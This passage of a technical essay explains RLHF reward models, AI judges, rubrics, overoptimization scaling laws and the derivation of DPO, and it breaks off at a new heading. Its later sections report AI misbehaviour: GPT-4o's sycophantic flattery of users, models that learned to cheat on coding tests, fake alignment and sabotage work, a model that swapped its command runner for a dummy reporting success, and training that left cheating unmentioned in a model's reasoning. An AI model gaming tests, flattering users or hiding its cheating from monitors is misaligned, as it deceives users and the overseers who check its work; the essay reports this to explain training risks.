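The combined model falls between the other two on both measures. As a remedy, the researchers trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of the range. This penalises answers that only some labellers would like. The better of two versions reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

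The Bradley–Terry formula may also be slightly wrong about pairs of similar answers. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, uses the formula to rank models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checked the formula against 1.8 million of the site's votes. Based on its results against other models, Llama 3 70B should have won 60.3% of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7%. Between versions of a single model, votes were as one-sided as the formula predicts for a score gap 37% larger. This is probably because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, while a choice between very different answers depends more on taste. Many of the pairs used to train a reward model are also near-copies, because both answers come from the same policy. The formula may be wrong about these pairs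 in the same way, but that is still only a hypothesis.

### How accurate reward models are now

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models and AI judges on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on rejecting off-topic answers and 96.7% on judging when to refuse, but 77.6% on mathematics and only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

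Unlike many questions of human preference, most of these questions have a right answer. By September 2026, much stronger models were available as judges, and Cao and colleagues tested 21 of them on data from 17 sources. The table shows how often Kimi K3, the best on average, picked the right answer from a pair. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the pairs | What decides the right answer | Kimi K3 |
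|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly correctness, safety and relevance | 94.4% |
| OpenAI's summarisation data | Labellers' choices | 72.9% |
| PPE Human Preference | Chatbot users' votes | 69.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 | Chatbot users' votes | 64.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, expert prompts | Chatbot users' votes | 59.0% |

The score on OpenAI's summarisation data is almost the same as the 73% agreement between two of the researchers who worked on it. So a model far more capable than any available in 2020 predicts one person's choice little better than another person would. Models have improved greatly on questions with right answers but much less on questions of taste.

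Reward models also make errors that disagreement between people doesn't explain. *DualEval* (2026) compared a public reward model with the developers' own private one on the same human choices. The public model predicted the winner 60% of the time on 376 general prompts and 57% of the time on 195 programming prompts, while the private model did so 74% of the time on both sets. Since both models were tested against the same noisy labels, the public model's extra errors must have come from the model or its training.

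The design of the reward model also matters. InstructGPT's reward model output a number, while newer generative reward models write out a judgement in words. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that most number-only models scored about 70% on long mathematical answers, while generative ones exceeded 90%.

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark may still work poorly in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks contain answers from many models, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's answers. If the policy's answers look very different from those in the benchmark, the benchmark accuracy can be misleading.

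### Asking a model instead of a person

AI feedback replaces the human labeller with a language model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic showed a model two answers and a written principle, asked which answer fitted the principle better, and used its choices to train a reward model for harmlessness. According to Lambert's textbook, one human preference costs $1 to more than $10, and one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $100,000 to more than $1 million from people, but less than $1,000 from a model.

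A developer can also use an existing AI model as a judge instead of training a reward model. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested both methods for comparing websites from a record of each site in use. An existing model needs no further training data, but a reward model trained on enough examples of the same task can be more accurate and cheaper to run, which matters because reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout.

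AI judges have their own biases. In tests for *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a generative judge changed its verdict on 22% of items when the order of the answers changed. A reward model that scored each answer separately did so on only 0.2%. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, with the order swapped, which doubles the number of calls. Scoring answers separately may also improve agreement with people. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that scores from AI models matched human preferences better than direct choices between two answers did.

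Style can mislead AI judges too. Cao and colleagues' 21 judges chose the better answer only 65% of the time on average on a set of pairs in which the better answer was plain and the worse one was elaborately formatted. The judges can also miss the point of a conversation. When a user greeted the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi, six of the seven people preferred an answer that played along and the seventh abstained, but 12 of the 21 judges preferred an answer explaining that the chatbot was an AI.

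AI feedback moves the difficulty into the written principles and how the judge model applies them. Written principles are easier to inspect than the habits of 40 labellers. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't define harm, so the result depends on the judge model's training, which may well have included human preferences with all the problems described above.

### Rubrics

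A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of criteria. For the summary of the gymnast's post, it might give one point for mentioning his age and one for asking whether it is too late to start, and take away two for linking the question to San Jose. An AI judge marks each item, and the reward is the total. People agree much more about single qualities than about overall winners, so rubrics should produce more consistent scores.

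Someone has to write a rubric's criteria, often separately for each prompt, and that takes more time than ranking a few answers. Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts, and Cao and colleagues found that people and models weigh criteria differently. If a rubric only names the criteria, the weighting still depends on the judge. Cao and colleagues instead kept each judge's marks on 87 qualities and learned the weights from existing preference labels. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. On the three datasets where they tested this, about 128 to 256 labels were enough for most of the gain. A developer could therefore adapt a cheap judge to its own standards with a few hundred human labels, but it would have to choose whose labels to use.

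Judges can also disagree about individual criteria, including some of the most important ones. When two AI judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. Agreement was high on qualities such as conciseness.

### Automatic checks and graders of method

A verifiable reward needs no judge. A short program can tell with certainty whether an answer contains the letter "u", using almost no compute, while the best reward model in Malik and colleagues' tests often misjudged whether answers followed such instructions. About a quarter of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model contained an explicit constraint. A program could not check all of those constraints, and no program can decide whether a story is moving or an email is tactful.

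With automatic checks, the hard part is choosing what to check. A unit test shows whether code gives the right output for certain inputs, but not whether a colleague could read the code or whether the model broke something else while writing it. Good tasks with reliable tests are also expensive to create, though reusing them can keep the cost per score low.

Thinking Machines Lab used an AI agent to grade many of Inkling 2 Small's coding tasks, which was meant to cover some of what unit tests miss. The company says the new model follows instructions better than its predecessor, considers changes carefully and checks its work without being asked. The company also changed much else in the training, so the grader may not be the only cause of these improvements.

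A grader takes more compute than a test and reintroduces judgement. Engineers disagree about when a small fix should become a larger rewrite, and whoever writes the grader's instructions has to choose one view. The tests still limit the harm from a mistaken view of good working habits, because it cannot make failing code pass.

### Judging is easier than demonstrating

Defenders of RLHF can accept all these problems and still argue that an imperfect reward can teach a model something. People can often recognise a better answer that they couldn't have written, and comparisons use that ability. Random mistakes matter less than you would expect from the accuracy figures. If labellers prefer the more accurate of two summaries 70% of the time, a thousand comparisons leave almost no doubt that accuracy should raise the score, even though about 300 of them favour the less accurate summary.

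InstructGPT is good evidence that a reward can be useful even when the reward model makes errors and the instructions to labellers conflict. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time, so the two sets of priorities evidently agreed on most prompts.

Malik and colleagues found that a better reward model does not always produce a better policy. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that suited the policy all raised its average to about 60, although their scores on the paper's benchmark ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. Sharing a starting model with the policy mattered more than the benchmark score. Reward models built from a different starting model often failed to improve the policy, even with top benchmark scores.

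SFT avoids only some of these problems. If the people who write example answers follow the same instructions and share the same preference for caution, the model will learn to hedge from their examples instead of from a score. But SFT preserves more of the disagreement between writers. If only 40% of the example answers mentioned the Pell Grant, the model would learn to mention it about 40% of the time, so low-income students would sometimes hear about it. A policy trained to maximise a single score would almost never mention it.

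## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward

Training can go wrong even when the reward model ranks most answers correctly. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The overrated answers matter more as training continues. Overoptimization begins when the quality people want starts to fall while the measured reward keeps rising.

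*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The first two have a probability of 49% each, and their acceptability to people is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. The reward gives acceptability a weight of 60% and some irrelevant quality a weight of 40%. If only the third answer has this quality, the three rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward looks sound on the original model's answers, because 98% of them are one of the first two, which it ranks correctly.

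With a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the penalty's coefficient. A lower *β* lets the policy move further from the original model.

| KL coefficient | Probability of the third answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
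| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mainly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, but later it replaces the good answer with the rare bad one. The average reward rises in every row, so it can't be used to detect this change.

A language model can also write answers unlike any in the comparison data. Optimisation changes which answers the reward model has to score, and so where it has to extrapolate (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score answers containing apologies highly. If few answers in the comparison data apologise, this error hardly affects the reward model's measured accuracy, but the language model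 can learn to apologise all the time.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with human labellers is expensive, because they have to judge many answers at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a reward model. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of what people want and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

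They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the model's parameters, but the selected answers still have a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones. The KL divergence between the two is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10 for *n* = 60,000.

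One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model liked slightly better than the sponge. Results for single questions jump about like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted the gold score with

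$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score is measured relative to the starting policy's average. The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. A higher α means faster improvement, and a higher β bends the curve down sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

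Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad R^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}; \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad R^*_{\text{RL}} = \beta\, d^*_{\text{RL}}$$

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at 1 when *d* is 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, reached by choosing from about 147 answers. The whole gain disappears when *d* reaches 4, but that would take about 24 million answers per prompt. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 0.74 when *d* is 7.4, a KL divergence of 55, and the gain disappears at a divergence of about 400. A developer can reach that point without a comparable amount of computation, because each further update moves the policy a little more.

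In the experiments too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a given divergence does not carry the same risk under both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at equal proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models made overoptimization milder. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. A small change in β can move the peak a long way, because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's position. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to about 245 and raises the gold score there from 0.74 to 1.25.

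More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons improved it greatly. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

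Gao and colleagues relate the curves to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish several ways this can happen, and two of them account for most of what they saw. One is random error. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, an answer's expected gold score above the average would be a fixed fraction of its proxy score above the average:

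$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy would be only 1 point above average on the gold score. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall as the proxy rose.

The reversal happens only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data. If longer answers were nearly always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They think that such errors explain most of the β term, and that larger reward models have a lower β because they extrapolate better.

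The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the curves show how far the proxies diverged from the gold model, but not how far labellers' choices diverge from what people want. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and may have shared some errors. Real training could go wrong sooner than these curves suggest.

### Tests on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The 2022 experiments had not settled how the best attainable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. In the new experiments, it grew roughly as √(log *M*). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for a straight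 line. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

Growth this slow means that each tenfold increase in labelling brings slightly less than the one before. The researchers' theory also gives an upper limit on the gain:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of gold scores among answers, *K* is the KL divergence allowed for the policy, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 units.

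Those units do not carry over directly to PPO, because Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and a reweighting of answers the model had already written, without training a policy. Their labels also came from a model. But the slow growth suggests that collecting more labels is an expensive way to prevent overoptimisation.

Removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

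### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

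This reward came from human preferences and was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it measures whether a user is pleased at that moment. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed.

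OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without acting on two warnings. Its researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model, and some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI went with their judgement. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began returning to the previous version, which took about a day.

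The trial with users was a poor check on this reward. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. In terms of the gold and proxy experiment, OpenAI was checking one proxy against a very similar one. Gao and colleagues studied a slightly different case, in which training goes on too long against a fixed reward. Here the reward itself had changed, and a shorter run might have produced a milder version of the same fault.

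### Cheating on tests at Anthropic

Automatic rewards also go wrong through reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used synthetic documents to teach a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in its real training, where the reward was for passing automatic tests.

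The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage work. The researchers noticed because they ran evaluations designed to reveal such behaviour. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was getting steadily better at coding.

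RLHF on ordinary chat requests made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Three measures were effective: using RLHF on a wider range of situations, preventing the cheating, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last seems to have stopped the model from connecting cheating with bad conduct in general.

It is uncertain how often cheating leads to wider misbehaviour. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment on open models in 2026, the models cheated consistently, but the other misbehaviour appeared only in some runs. Another experiment trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, by reinforcement learning alone, with no documents about cheating. Both learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. But neither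 showed any real increase in misbehaviour on tests unrelated to reward. The synthetic documents may therefore have been important to Anthropic's result, though the models and tasks also differed.

Supervised fine-tuning does not reliably prevent this. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment that checks separately whether a model passes the tests and whether it solves the mathematics problem, so that they could count cheating exactly. The model learned to cheat even when only 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task. A developer who skips reinforcement learning and fine-tunes on a stronger model's answers avoids the amplification, but the model can still learn to cheat from those answers.

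### Pressure on written reasoning at Google

Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. If training also rewards or penalises what that reasoning contains, pressure not to cheat can lead the model to cheat less or to mention cheating less.

In a small Google training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating less and seems to have cheated more. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the true amount of cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end,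 about 46 of them unmentioned.

Google found this by analysing an existing run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before once its reasoning was excluded from the training signal. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning its cheating. The cheating appeared in solutions to tasks, which suggests that the rewards were automatic, like those in Anthropic's study, rather than based on human preferences.

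A developer can also put pressure on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such incident at the company. The damage is hard to repair because it affects the evidence a developer would use to find it. Google's figures come from comparing the reasoning with the solutions, which is possible only if the cheating leaves traces in the solutions.

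### What the defences achieve and cost

Developers have several ways to limit overoptimization against a learned reward. The table gives approximate compute and memory requirements for PPO with four 7-billion-parameter models. With one reward model and a KL penalty, training takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token and 252 GB of memory, excluding activations.

| Defence | Operations per parameter per token | Memory | Human comparisons |
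|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2 of the 20 | 14 of the 252 GB | None |
| Early stopping | None | None | About 3,800 for ten checks |
| Five reward models instead of one | 8 more | 56 GB more | None |
| Four rounds of comparisons instead of one | Little, apart from retraining the reward model | None | Up to four times as many |

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but Gao and colleagues found it surprisingly weak. In their experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner, so stopping the run early would have worked as well. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

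The finding is compatible with OpenAI's experience that InstructGPT needed some penalty, because a penalty can still stop a policy from optimising the reward too far. But developers can't learn from the penalty itself where that point is, and OpenAI had to rely on people's ratings to choose the penalty's strength.

Early stopping saves compute because the run is shorter, but deciding when to stop costs money, since the gold score exists only in experiments. Suppose a developer has people compare the policy's answers with the SFT model's at ten points in training. Measuring each preference rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 comparisons, or 3,840 in all. At Lambert's figure of $1 to $10 per comparison, this would cost roughly $4,000 to $40,000. An AI judge is much cheaper, but one that shares the reward model's errors will miss the peak in quality.

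The peak also limits how much compute preference training can usefully use, because more compute beyond that point makes the model worse unless the reward also improves. A reliable unit test can keep giving a useful signal for much longer, which helps to explain why the very large reinforcement learning runs of 2026 were mostly for coding and reasoning.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest score or by lowering the score where the models disagree. If only one of five models overrates the tornado answer to the riddle, taking the lowest score removes the effect of its mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly cautious scoring reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) write in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Models trained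 on the same comparisons can share errors. If labellers like confident answers, for example, all five models will probably overrate them.

How much compute and memory an ensemble adds depends on the size of its reward models. In the table, four more reward models add 40% to the operations but less to the running time, because scoring a finished answer is much faster than writing one. For InstructGPT, which had a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, four more would have added 48 GB of memory to a total of about 3,260 GB.

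Collecting fresh comparisons goes closer to the cause. The developer trains the policy for a while, has people compare its new answers, retrains the reward model on them and continues. The reward model then learns about the kinds of answer the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. If *k* rounds each cover an equal part of the distance, the gold score becomes

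$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the earlier constants of 0.3 and 0.1, four rounds would raise the score at a KL divergence of 55 from 0.74 to 1.76. This is almost certainly too optimistic, because the formula makes the best attainable score proportional to the number of rounds, with no upper limit. The researchers expected the formula to break down when each round becomes too short. Experiments by Wolf and colleagues, described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), show that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but that each round gains less than the last.

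A developer could avoid paying for four times as many labels by dividing one labelling budget between the four rounds. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found suggests that a reward model trained on a quarter of the comparisons would be only slightly worse. This would be worthwhile if the law holds for PPO and each round stays well above the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model continuously instead, by giving it information about the policy's internal state during training. The internal states for overoptimised answers look clearly different from those for normal ones, so they may reveal overoptimisation before people notice it.

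These defences help when a reward model misjudges what labellers or users would say. They would have done much less about GPT-4o's flattery, because new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have come from the same users and favoured the same agreeable answers. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trial users like the model. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback before a launch. These measures take testers' time and can delay a release, but they add almost nothing to the cost of training.

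## Direct preference optimisation: training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on people's comparisons without first training a reward model on them. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept InstructGPT's reinforcement learning objective, the reward minus a KL penalty, and derived the policy that maximises it. This let them train the policy with nearly the same loss that OpenAI had used for its reward model.

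### From the best policy to a loss

For a reward *r* and a KL coefficient β, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy, as already noted, weights each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β). Dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the results add up to one:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

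Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy's log-ratio, h_r, which compares its probability for an answer with the reference model's:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_r(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad h_r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting this back into the objective also shows why no other policy does better:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

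The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r.

Nobody can use the formula for π_r directly, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10¹⁸⁸ possible answers of 40 tokens. PPO avoids computing this sum by using sampled answers to move towards π_r in small steps.

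DPO gets round it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), so it cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\left[h_r(x,y_w) - h_r(x,y_l)\right]$$

The earlier example with three possible answers is small enough to check this by hand. With a β of 0.1, the best policy is as follows.

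| Answer | Original probability | Best policy's probability | β × log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 78% | 0.047 | 0.54 |
| Second | 49% | 13% | −0.133 | 0.36 |
| Third | 2% | 9% | 0.147 | 0.64 |

Each reward is higher than the number to its left by β log *Z*, which is 0.493, so the differences between answers are the same in both columns. For example, the first answer scores 0.18 higher than the second.

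The last step is to replace the unknown best policy with the policy in training, whose log-ratio is h_θ, and fit it to the labellers' choices, just as OpenAI fitted its reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\left[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\right]\Big)\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward. They prove that for any reward function there is an implicit reward that predicts the same preferences and leads to the same best policy, so the substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can represent. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any answer.

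### One comparison, worked through

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has −3. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a predicted 62% probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

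A training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is the better one. That probability is 38% here, and would be 62% if the two log-ratios were swapped. At the start of training it is 50% for every pair, because the policy equals the reference model. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

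The coefficient β controls how far the policy moves before the steps become small. A 95% predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred requires its log-ratio to exceed the rejected answer's by about 29 if β is 0.1, and about 147 if β is 0.02.

### What DPO saves

DPO needs no value model and no separate reward model, and it generates no answers during training. Because the dataset is fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities for its answers once, store them and remove the reference model from memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO then needs 112 GB of memory excluding activations, the same as SFT. It needs 126 GB if the reference model stays loaded, compared with 252 GB for PPO. *WildTrace* (2026) reports a full pass of DPO over the preference data for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on eight GPUs.

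DPO reduces training time by more than it reduces the number of operations. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, for a total of between 133,000 and 299,000 answers. One pass of DPO over them with the 175-billion-parameter model would have taken roughly 4 to 10 petaflop/s-days, if every sequence is padded to full length as in the earlier estimates. The reinforcement learning loop took at most about 11 petaflop/s-days, but it ran its operations about five times as slowly, so DPO would probably have finished in less than a fifth of the time.

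However, DPO might not have avoided OpenAI's largest use of compute in RLHF, which was training on pretraining text to protect GPT-3's other skills. OpenAI would still have needed that text if DPO had damaged those skills as PPO did.

Without a reward model, DPO can learn only from prompts that have comparisons. InstructGPT's policy could also train on unlabelled customer prompts, because the reward model scored its answers. Rafailov and colleagues raised the possibility of having the DPO policy label new answers itself, but left it for later work.

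### What DPO leaves unchanged

Someone still has to decide what makes one answer better than another, write instructions and collect the comparisons. If labellers favour long or agreeable answers, DPO trains the model to write them. DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that each answer has a single score.

The two methods agree closely in the Pell Grant example. DPO's loss on those comparisons is lowest when the margin is about 0.41, the same score gap that a reward model would learn. With a β of 0.1, the log-ratios then differ by about 4.1, which turns even odds into odds of 58 to 1 against mentioning the grant. A model that mentioned it half the time before training would now mention it less than 2% of the time, although 40% of users want to hear about it.

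A developer can test a separate reward model before training the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a study of attempts to remove biases from rewards, points out that DPO's implicit reward exists only after training. A developer who finds that a reward model overrates apologies can correct it first. With DPO, the same fault shows up in the finished policy, and the developer has to change the data or the loss and train again.

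### Answers that are not in the data

The derivation assumes that the comparisons provide information about every possible answer. A real dataset usually contains two answers per prompt, or a handful at most, and DPO's loss depends only on those answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a small example. A prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons: one labeller preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the policy treats these two answers alike. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% would do that, but so would nearly 0%, nearly 0% and nearly 100%, even though nobody has judged the third answer.

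Reinforcement learning could also move towards the third answer if the reward model scored it too highly. But the KL penalty would rise as the policy began to write that answer during training. If the reference model gave the answer a probability of 2%, the penalty for writing it every time would be β × log 50, or about 3.9β. DPO generates no answers during training, so it never measures the divergence on the policy's own answers.

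Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into a theorem. They show that DPO can guarantee the best policy only if the data satisfy what they call global coverage. When the answers in the data come from the reference model, this means that there is some constant *C* such that, for every policy the training could produce and every answer,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

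A language model gives most possible answers a tiny probability, so *C* would have to be extremely large. Reinforcement learning needs the condition to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because its penalty keeps the policy there. Without global coverage, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

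Song and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh answers from the policy. These answers need no labels or scores. The combination beat DPO on Reddit summaries and general chat, but it requires some of the generation that DPO was meant to avoid.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

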